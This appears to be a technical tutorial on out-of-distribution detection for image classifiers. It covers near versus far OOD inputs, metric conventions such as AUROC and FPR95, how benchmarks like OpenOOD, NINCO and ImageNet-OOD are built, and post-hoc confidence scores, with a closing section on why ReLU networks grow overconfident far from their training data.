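# Telling near and far out-of-distribution images from familiar ones, and using them to validate detection thresholds

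## In-distribution, near and far inputs, and the detection threshold

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not resemble an image classifier's training data while the classifier is in use. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a widely used research collection of small colour photographs, has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns one of these classes to every image, even if none of them fits. It may label a leopard "cat", and it will label an orange or the static from a broken camera as an animal or a vehicle.

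The last step of the computation makes this unavoidable. For each class the network produces a raw number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into ten probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so the known classes receive all of the probability whatever the picture shows. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets 69%. Raising that logit to 5 gives it 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top probability averaged 91%.

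Softmax is only part of the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then shown an airplane. Its training rewarded only features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane shares some features with dogs, the network can label it a dog with high confidence, even though the two look nothing alike to a person.

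### What a detector adds

A detector gives each image $x$ a numerical score $S(x)$. Here, a higher score means the image is more like the training data. An engineer picks a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the system accepts the image and uses the classifier's label; otherwise, it rejects the image and discards the label. What happens to a rejected image depends on the application. For medical diagnosis, *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) suggests passing it to a human expert.

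The simplest score is the top softmax probability. It can still be useful despite the 91% figure, because genuine digits tend to score even higher. A detector needs scores in the right order and a threshold in the right place, so a score of 91% doesn't have to mean a 91% chance of being correct.

### The leopard, the orange and the static

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, an unseen photograph of a dog from the same collection is in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The leopard, the orange and the static are all out-of-distribution (OOD), but to very different degrees. Winkens and colleagues call inputs near-OOD when they are meaningfully similar to the familiar ones, as a leopard is to CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, and far-OOD when they are unrelated, like the orange, which resembles nothing in CIFAR-10. Static is even farther from the training data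 than the orange.

They also argue that near cases are more common in practice. A system that reads medical scans will often receive scans of patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but rarely scans from a completely broken sensor.

Researchers draw the line between near and far in different places, depending on how they measure nearness. The leopard and the orange are both classes in CIFAR-100, a sister collection to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Winkens and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some forty detection methods on common test sets, places all of it in the near group for CIFAR-10 because both collections show specific objects. Its far group contains digits, textures and scenes. Some cases are so near that one could dispute whether they are new at all. Among the worst failures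 Winkens and colleagues report are pickup trucks and buses, which their network could not tell from the automobiles and trucks it had trained on.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work, including theoretical work, had never formally defined OOD data, and they give a definition. A distribution is OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability and essentially none of the ID distribution's. The definition applies to image-label pairs, so a new class such as "leopard" satisfies it automatically because no training pair has that label. A detector, however, receives only the image and reduces it to one score. Two distributions whose image-label pairs never overlap can therefore have heavily overlapping scores, which is largely why near-OOD detection is difficult.

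### New classes and changed appearances

An input can also differ from the training data without showing anything new. For example, fog changes how a dog looks, but the image still shows a dog. Researchers call a change in how a known class looks, such as blur, fog or a different camera, a covariate shift. They call a change in what the image shows, such as a new class, a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two as separate axes and defines them by how images $X$ and classes $C$ change between training and testing. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(C \mid X)$ stays the same, so the images differ but the rule for naming them does not. Under semantic shift, as the paper defines it, $P(C \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same.

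Treating $P(X)$ as fixed is an idealisation, because leopards bring new images as well as a new label, so $P(X)$ changes too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift more simply as the appearance of classes absent from training.

Real test sets often mix the two kinds of shift. A leopard image from CIFAR-100 is close to a pure semantic shift from CIFAR-10, because both datasets are subsets of one larger collection and their images look similar. Street photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level image statistics, so a detector can use either difference to flag them.

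Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted images, such as the dog in fog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most work takes "out-of-distribution" to mean a new class, but some researchers also want to reject covariate-shifted images because classifiers often get them wrong. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this gives up on the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. They think a good system should accept both training-like ID and covariate-shifted ID inputs, and reject both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Existing detectors don't separate these groups cleanly. The score distributions in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) show that, for all seven detectors examined, a threshold low enough to accept the correctly classified covariate-shifted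 images also accepts many images from new classes.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for this pair. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this problem and used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming how common OOD inputs are. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies across its whole range. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1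 is perfect. On the digits and noise described above, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.90.

Most papers report AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. But a runtime monitor, the component that accepts or rejects a model's predictions while the system operates, needs a fixed threshold because it has to decide on each image as it arrives. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave the system unsafe.

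The usual compromise is to report one point on the curve. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%. Lower is better. A detector that scores at random also accepts 95% of OOD inputs, so chance level is 95%, not 50%.

### The same error under opposite names

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and its meaning depends on which class the writer calls positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the well-known ODIN detector, treats ID images as positive. A false positive is then an OOD image that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is a miss rate, as defined above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD images as positive. A false positive is then an ID image that the detector rejects, so FPR95 is the false-alarm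 rate when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Zhang and colleagues use this second convention in OpenOOD v1.5.

Dang and colleagues treat the inputs that the classifier gets wrong as positives, and they list the false *negative* rate at 95% true *negative* rate among the standard measures. Both terms are reversed from the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, so this is again a miss rate, but for wrong predictions instead of OOD inputs.

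Recent papers still differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, treats anomalies as positive. Software libraries differ too. The pytorch-ood library, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, assigns the positive label to OOD inputs, whereas the detectors library assigns it to ID inputs. The choice does not affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the probability unchanged. It can change FPR95, so readers have to check how each paper defines that metric before comparing results.

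### One threshold, two distances

To calculate how much nearness matters, suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have the same spread but a mean lower by $d$. The difference $d$ is small for near inputs such as the leopard and large for far ones such as static.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is −1.645, the point below which 5% of ID scores fall. The miss rate is the fraction of OOD scores above the threshold, $\Phi(1.645 - d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. AUROC is the probability that a random ID score exceeds a random OOD score. The ID score minus the OOD score is normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

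| Distance $d$ | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (near) | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 4 (far) | 0.998 | 1% |

The threshold is −1.645 in every row. At $d = 4$ it lets through about one OOD input in a hundred, which would be acceptable in many applications. At $d = 1$ it lets through three in four, and a detector scoring at random would let through only somewhat more. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a reading of AUROC that they call debatable, in which 0.70 to 0.80 is "fair" and 0.90 or above is "excellent". By that scale, the detector is fair at $d = 1$, where its AUROC is 0.76, and excellent at $d = 2$, even though it misses more than a third of OOD inputs there.

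To catch 95% of near inputs ($d = 1$), the threshold would have to rise to 0.645, but the system would then reject 74% of the ordinary images it is meant to classify.

The two 74% figures match because the spreads are equal. With unequal spreads, the two versions of FPR95 differ. If the OOD scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the miss rate at 5% false alarms is 25%, while the false-alarm rate at 5% misses is 61%. Two papers could report those two numbers as FPR95 for the same detector on the same images.

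Pooling near and far inputs hides poor detection of the near ones. Winkens and colleagues criticize benchmarks for giving a single statistic for each pair of datasets, which cannot separate performance on near inputs from performance on far ones. With nine inputs at $d = 4$ for every one at $d = 1$, the pooled AUROC is 0.97 and the pooled miss rate is 8%. Both figures seem good, but about nine in ten of the misses are near inputs.

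Two bell curves simplify real scores, but they match some recent results rather well. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a detector built on CLIP, a large model that relates images to text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 37% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on handwritten digits. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.918, from which the equal-spread model also predicts an FPR95 of 37%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.842 and the FPR95 was 60%, compared with a predicted 59%.

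An engineer could set the threshold in this example without any OOD images, since the 5% point depends only on ID scores. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that for real detectors, too, ID data are enough to keep the false-alarm rate tolerable, but trading it off against the miss rate requires OOD data. The result of that trade-off depends on which OOD data the engineer collects. If tested only on static, the threshold of −1.645 would pass with a 1% miss rate, even though it would miss three in four leopards.

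## How near and far test sets are defined and built

For a dog classifier, a wolf is clearly nearer than a house number. A test set also needs a rule for harder cases, such as whether pickles are a new class for a classifier trained on cucumbers. Benchmark builders have based such rules on the meanings of class names, agreed lists of datasets, and measurements of how often neural networks confuse the classes.

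### Similarity between classes

Rules based on meaning usually rely on WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a tree, with broad terms above narrower ones. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its classes from that tree. The full version, ImageNet-21K, has about 21,000 classes. Large-scale work on OOD detection usually uses a subset, ImageNet-1K, as the ID data. It has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. The other 20,000 classes seem a convenient source of OOD test images, because ImageNet's makers gathered all the images in the same way.

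Vaze and colleagues used that supply in 2022 to build their Semantic Shift Benchmark, choosing classes by their distance in the WordNet tree. Its harder half, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images in 980 classes.

Tree distance is an unreliable guide to what a photograph shows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, point out that "police dog" sits neither above nor below any other dog class, although most of its images show German shepherds. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of "scuba diver" and "aqualung", which are far apart in the tree even though nearly every image in either class shows a diver wearing an aqualung.

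### The OpenOOD groups

OpenOOD v1.5 assigns whole datasets to the near or the far group. Zhang and colleagues set up four benchmarks, one for each ID dataset:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
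| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers, Textures of surface patterns and Places365 of scenes. The iNaturalist set shows plant species, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K for researchers with less computing power.

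Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets for the two CIFAR benchmarks by content, putting images of specific objects in the near group and images of digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because these overlapped with the known classes.

That approach does not work for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, putting the hard ones in the near group and the easy ones in the far group. A lower average score on the ImageNet near group is therefore not evidence that resemblance makes detection harder, because the datasets were put there for their low scores. The grouping could change as detectors improve.

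For CIFAR, images whose content is further from the ID data aren't always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the top softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group, so it separates the far images from the ID images slightly less well.

Each near group includes at least one dataset from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard for ImageNet-1K. This keeps covariate shift low, so a detector can't do well by noticing a different camera or file format. Zhang and colleagues left out two once-popular test sets because their images had obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. They also decided against splitting the classes of a single dataset, such as using six CIFAR-10 classes for training and the other four for testing. Such splits produce good near-OOD tests, but with very few classes.

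The benchmark sets aside some OOD images for tuning detectors before the final test. These are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a near dataset, for CIFAR, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a far dataset, for ImageNet. A detector tuned on the ImageNet set may therefore handle far inputs better than near ones.

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) use these near and far groups unchanged for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, which compares four ways of training a classifier.

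### Measuring confusion between classes

Winkens and colleagues proposed measuring nearness directly with the confusion log probability (CLP), which measures how often a classifier mistakes OOD images for known classes even after training on labelled examples of both. An existing measure, openness, compares only the number of classes in training and testing, so it does not account for what the classes look like. Another compares raw pixels, which can only identify nearly identical images.

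The calculation starts with an ensemble, a group of $N$ networks trained independently on the ID and OOD classes together. Winkens and colleagues used an ensemble because its averaged probabilities tend to be better calibrated than a single network's. They trained five networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on 486 classes: all those in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Places365, plus one class of random noise.

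Each network then receives OOD images held out from training and assigns a probability to every class. If network $j$ gives class $k$ the probability $p^j(k \mid x)$ for image $x$, the ensemble's average is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p^j(k \mid x)$$

Adding $c_k(x)$ over the known classes $C_{\text{in}}$ gives the total probability that the ensemble wrongly assigns to known classes. The last steps are to average this total over all the held-out images in the OOD set $D$ and take the logarithm:

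$$\mathrm{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

Suppose the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, and the ensemble gives them total probabilities of 0.12, 0.03 and 0.30 on three leopard images. The average is 0.15, and its natural logarithm, the CLP, is −1.9. If three orange images get 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, the average is 0.0005 and the CLP is −7.6. A CLP closer to zero means the class is nearer to the known classes.

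CLP averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a few confusing images can dominate the result. A set of a thousand images would also have a CLP of −7.6 if one image had a probability of 0.5 and the rest had zero, even though that one image is very near.

Winkens and colleagues computed a CLP for each OOD class and reported the lowest and highest values for each pair of datasets. The last column below gives these values as average probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

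| ID data | OOD data | CLP of the OOD classes | Probability given to known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.0002% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | −15.7 | 0.00002% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |

Datasets overlap in how easily their classes are confused with the familiar ones, which is a problem for any scheme that labels whole datasets near or far. The nearest scene classes in Places365 are more easily confused with CIFAR-10 than the farthest classes in CIFAR-100 are, yet in OpenOOD all of CIFAR-100 counts as near and all of Places365 as far. The Places365 images that Zhang and colleagues removed may include some of the nearest ones. When Winkens and colleagues grouped classes by mutual confusion, "orange" and "apple"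 were closer to the house numbers than to the rest of CIFAR-100.

CLP is asymmetric. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, every CIFAR-10 class is fairly near. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the CIFAR-100 classes range from very near to far. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has a class similar to almost any animal or vehicle, while CIFAR-10 has nothing similar to an orange.

CLP needs enough labelled OOD images from every class of interest for both training and testing, so it can describe a benchmark but can't measure an unforeseen input in a working system. Its values for far data are calculated from tiny probabilities, because the ensemble classified the house numbers, scenes and noise almost perfectly. Winkens and colleagues caution that the order of these far datasets is only as reliable as the networks' calibration.

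The scale also has no natural point at which near becomes far. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) set the boundary at −6.5, which they chose by hand to separate their datasets. They called a pair of datasets far if its whole range was below −6.5, near if none of it was, and "near & far" if the range crossed the boundary. Their range for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, −7.25 to −6.27, crosses it, but they still discuss the pair as far.

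The cut-off doesn't apply to the values in the table, because Keshtmand and colleagues computed CLP differently. They used three smaller networks and measured the probability assigned to each known class separately across the whole OOD dataset, so their result depends on the number of known classes. Suppose the known classes together receive 5% of the probability for OOD images, spread evenly. With ten known classes, each gets 0.5%, for a CLP of −5.3, which counts as near. With a hundred, each gets 0.05%, for a CLP of −7.6, which counts as far. The original formula adds up the probabilities of the known classes first, so it gives −3.0 in both cases.

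The change reverses some labels. Winkens and colleagues call CIFAR-10 near when CIFAR-100 is the ID data, and call CIFAR-100 a mixture of near and far when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. Keshtmand and colleagues swap these two labels.

### Difficulty levels for each model

A class that confuses one network may be easy for another. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, therefore builds a separate test for each model. It starts with a large pool of OOD classes, such as those in ImageNet-21K but not in ImageNet-1K. For each class, the evaluator computes a severity score, which is the average confidence that the model assigns to images of that class:

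$$s(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the images of OOD class $\bar{y}$, and $\kappa$ is the detector's confidence score. High confidence on images from an unknown class is a mistake, so a high score means a hard class. The evaluator ranks the classes by severity and picks groups at eleven levels, from 0 (easiest) through 5 (median) to 10 (hardest).

This approach requires no ensemble and no training on OOD images, but it does need images sorted by class. It also defines a class's nearness relative to a particular model, so violins might be at level 2 for one network and level 8 for another.

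Galil and colleagues argue that the levels allow a fair comparison of models, because each model is tested on classes at the same percentile of difficulty for that model. However, two models at level 5 may be tested on different images, and changing the confidence score also changes the test. The levels are also relative to each model, so even one that detects almost every OOD input has a level 10. The level number alone therefore doesn't measure how many OOD inputs a model would miss.

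### Known objects in OOD test sets

All of these methods assume that the OOD images don't show known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for ImageNet-1K by inspecting 400 random images from each commonly used test set, leaving out the unclear cases. They found known objects in most of the sets, often in large numbers:

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (50 scene classes) | 59.5% |
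| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the supposedly new class is a known class or part of one. "Hayfield" in Places overlaps with "hay" in ImageNet-1K, and "pickle" in ImageNet-O overlaps with "cucumber". The rest is incidental, meaning that the class is new but the picture also contains a known object. Images of the texture "striped" often show zebras, and photographs of table knives often include a plate.

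Contamination can penalise the better detector. One image in the Species set shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer, a strong modern network, recognised the oranges with 53% confidence. That was above its threshold of 38%, so the benchmark counted a miss. The older, weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with 21% confidence. That was below the same threshold, so the benchmark counted a successful detection.

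Contamination also limits the score that any detector can reach. A perfect detector would give every image with a known object an ordinary ID score and every other image a lower score. On SSB-hard, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would accept 95% of the 41.6% of images that are contaminated, for an FPR95 of about 40%. Its AUROC would be about 0.79, because it would rank the clean images perfectly and the contaminated ones at chance. The 41.6% estimate is based on 400 images and is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet, so that group is "near" partly because many of its images aren't OOD at all.

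Selecting images for difficulty may increase the share of test images that show known classes. ImageNet-O contains only images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident, and Galil and colleagues set severity levels by ranking classes by confidence. Their pool includes the class "orange tree", although "orange" is a known class. A good classifier should be confident about pictures of orange trees that show the fruit, which would push the class towards the hardest levels.

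When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples, miss rates fell sharply, in some cases by more than half. Of two detectors on a Vision Transformer, the stronger usually improved more. On the Species dataset, they report an improvement of 33.2% for a score based on distances between the network's internal features, compared with 25.6% for the top softmax probability.

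### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that people must check every image to make a test set both clean and difficult, because a program that could do the filtering would already have solved the problem the set is meant to test. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest mainly from collections of food, household objects and scenes, or from websites such as Flickr. They consulted WordNet's definitions, species classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether each candidate class was new. An ImageNet class often has several names, and they excluded any candidate that fitted even one of them. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the known class lists "orangutan" alongside the scientific name of the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it lacks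 external ears and so isn't a sea lion.

They then checked the images themselves instead of hiring labellers. Because nobody can remember a thousand classes, the screen showed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions next to each picture. They deleted any image in which an object from a known class was even partly visible, as well as doubtful cases and pictures of animal tracks without the animal.

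Many of NINCO's remaining classes are close relatives of known ones, such as donuts, which networks confuse with bagels, and Galápagos fur seals, which they confuse with sea lions. OpenOOD places NINCO in its near group. Bitterwolf and colleagues also created simple synthetic test images, such as plain black ones, which they exclude from NINCO's averages.

The ranking of detectors changed on the new set, NINCO. For one Vision Transformer, ViM had been the best method on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score, overtook it. A variant of that distance rose from sixth place to second. Among networks using only the top softmax probability, a ConvNeXt overtook Vision Transformers pretrained with CLIP.

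NINCO differs from the older sets in its classes as well as its cleanliness, so these changes don't isolate the effect of contamination. The cleaned samples allow a more direct comparison because they keep the original classes. Results varied between those samples, but Bitterwolf and colleagues drew similar overall conclusions about methods and models from them and from NINCO.

NINCO's 64 classes were chosen for variety and difficulty. The NINCO paper acknowledges that no one can draw a random sample from everything a system might encounter. An average miss rate on NINCO therefore describes those 64 classes and doesn't estimate the miss rate in use.

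### ImageNet-OOD and the separation of the two shifts

NINCO solves the problem of known objects, but most of its images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet-1K in photographic style as well as content. *ImageNet-OOD* raises this objection to NINCO and OpenImage-O, and presents a dataset of the same name that changes the classes while keeping the look of the images as constant as possible.

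All 31,807 images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K. To avoid the contamination found in earlier selections from that collection, the dataset excludes every ImageNet-1K class and all the broader and narrower terms in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, is excluded because it covers the known class "ice cream". The dataset also excludes everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore" contains images of cattle, for instance, but is not listed above "cattle".

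Another rule excludes new classes that fall within a broader category the classifier may have learned. A network trained only to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as an unusual-looking animal instead of a new class, which would make it a covariate shift. ImageNet-OOD replaced each known class with the broadest category that still kept it apart from the other known classes, and excluded everything in that category. Choosing 637 visually distinguishable classes from the remainder took 20 hours, and checking for mislabelled images took six more. The check caught pairs such as violin and viola, which people can hardly tell apart unless they see both side by side.

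To test whether detectors respond to something other than the classes, the paper applied seven of them to networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so the detectors should perform at chance, and on ImageNet-OOD they did. But they flagged blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and scored noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. ImageNet-OOD therefore appears free of at least the crude image differences that an untrained network can pick up.

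When such differences were removed, most of the newer scores' apparent improvement over the top softmax probability disappeared. On OpenImage-O, the best newer score beat the top softmax probability by 5.5 points of AUROC (out of 100), averaged over 13 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight newer scores beat it by a full point. The two datasets contain different classes, so image style may not fully explain why the improvement was smaller on ImageNet-OOD.

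A further experiment, controlling for visual distance, compared ImageNet-OOD, which shows new classes in a familiar style, with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. It measured each test image's distance from its closest match in ImageNet-1K, using features from a network that had never trained on ImageNet. Detection generally improved with distance for both datasets, but at equal distances three newer scores flagged ImageNet-R images more readily. Distance from the training data therefore doesn't alone determine how easily a detector will flag an image, even when that distance is measured using another network's features.

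The strict rules also leave out some useful test cases. ImageNet-OOD has no animal or plant classes, and it excludes the closest relatives of known classes by design. Its images, which include fried eggs and capacitors, are near in appearance but often not in meaning. More than half of NINCO's classes are living species, and many of them look like known ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a dog classifier will accept a wolf could learn something from NINCO's fur seals, but ImageNet-OOD has no comparable case.

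## Scores computed from a trained classifier

The simplest detectors compute a score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces. Researchers call these scores post-hoc because they are computed after training and don't change the network's weights. They suit an engineer who has a working dog classifier and wants it to reject wolves, but lacks the resources to retrain it.

Just before computing the logits, the network condenses the image into a list of numbers called features, written $h(x)$. A ResNet-18, a small member of a standard family of image classifiers, has 512 features, and the larger ResNet-50 has 2,048. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Some detection scores use only the logits, while others measure how far $h(x)$ lies from the features of the training images. Distance scores can pick up differences that the logits lose, since ten logits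 can't preserve everything in 512 features.

### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

Three scores need nothing but the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ known classes:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The first score is the top softmax probability, which papers usually abbreviate to MSP. The original definition of the energy score has a minus sign. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the version above, without the minus sign, so a higher score means a more familiar image.

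Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −1, −2), each 3 lower. Softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits, so both images get a top probability of 0.976. Their maximum logits are 6 and 3, and their energy scores are 6.02 and 3.02. If familiar images tend to produce larger logits, the maximum logit and the energy score can help distinguish them in cases like this, where the softmax probabilities are identical.

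In both cases the energy is almost equal to the maximum logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows why:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{logit}} - \log S_{\text{softmax}}$$

When the top probability is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0 and the two scores are nearly equal. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested both scores on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using six OOD datasets, and found that their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002.

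Softmax has a further weakness when the known classes include many similar ones, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet-1K. Suppose a clear photograph of a terrier gives three terrier classes a logit of 12 each and the other 997 classes a logit of 0. The three classes split the probability, so each gets only about 33%. If an unfamiliar image gives one class a logit of 7 and the other 999 a logit of 0, its top class gets 52%. Softmax therefore ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the terrier, while the maximum logit (12 for the terrier against 7) and the energy (13.1 against 7.6) rank them correctly.

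Liang and colleagues propose a newer output score, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the largest logit and all the others:

$$S_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k} \left( \max_j z_j - z_k \right)$$

One objection to softmax is that it ignores the absolute size of the logits. LogitGap also ignores part of it, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the score. The two images in the first example therefore both score 4.5. LogitGap's advantage comes when the network is very sure. Softmax turns the logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) into top probabilities of 0.9999 and 1.0000, which are hard to tell apart, whereas their gaps are 10 and 20. On CIFAR-10, LogitGap raised AUROC over softmax by only about 0.008 on each of the two near datasets.

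Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap does no worse than softmax when softmax first divides the logits by a temperature above $2(K-1)$, which is 18 for ten classes. The proof doesn't cover the ordinary softmax score, which uses a temperature of 1. As the temperature rises, the softmax ranking also approaches LogitGap's, so the result becomes less informative.

### Why far inputs can fool output scores

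*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a large family of ReLU networks becomes more confident as inputs get farther from the training data. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most ResNets use it throughout.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$. Now take any image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries, and then stays in one region for good. From there on,

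$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

The gap between the top logit and any other logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$, except in the rare case where two classes have exactly the same slope. As the gap grows, the top class's softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, this probability is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The maximum logit and the energy have the same problem, because they also grow without limit whenever the winning logit has a positive slope.

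The theorem shows that softmax confidence need not fall with distance from the training data. However, it concerns inputs that no camera will produce, such as a photograph of an orange with its pixel values multiplied by 20, which would exceed the maximum brightness. We therefore can't use it to predict how a network will treat a particular picture of an orange. The proof also doesn't apply directly to Vision Transformers, which contain operations that are not piecewise linear.

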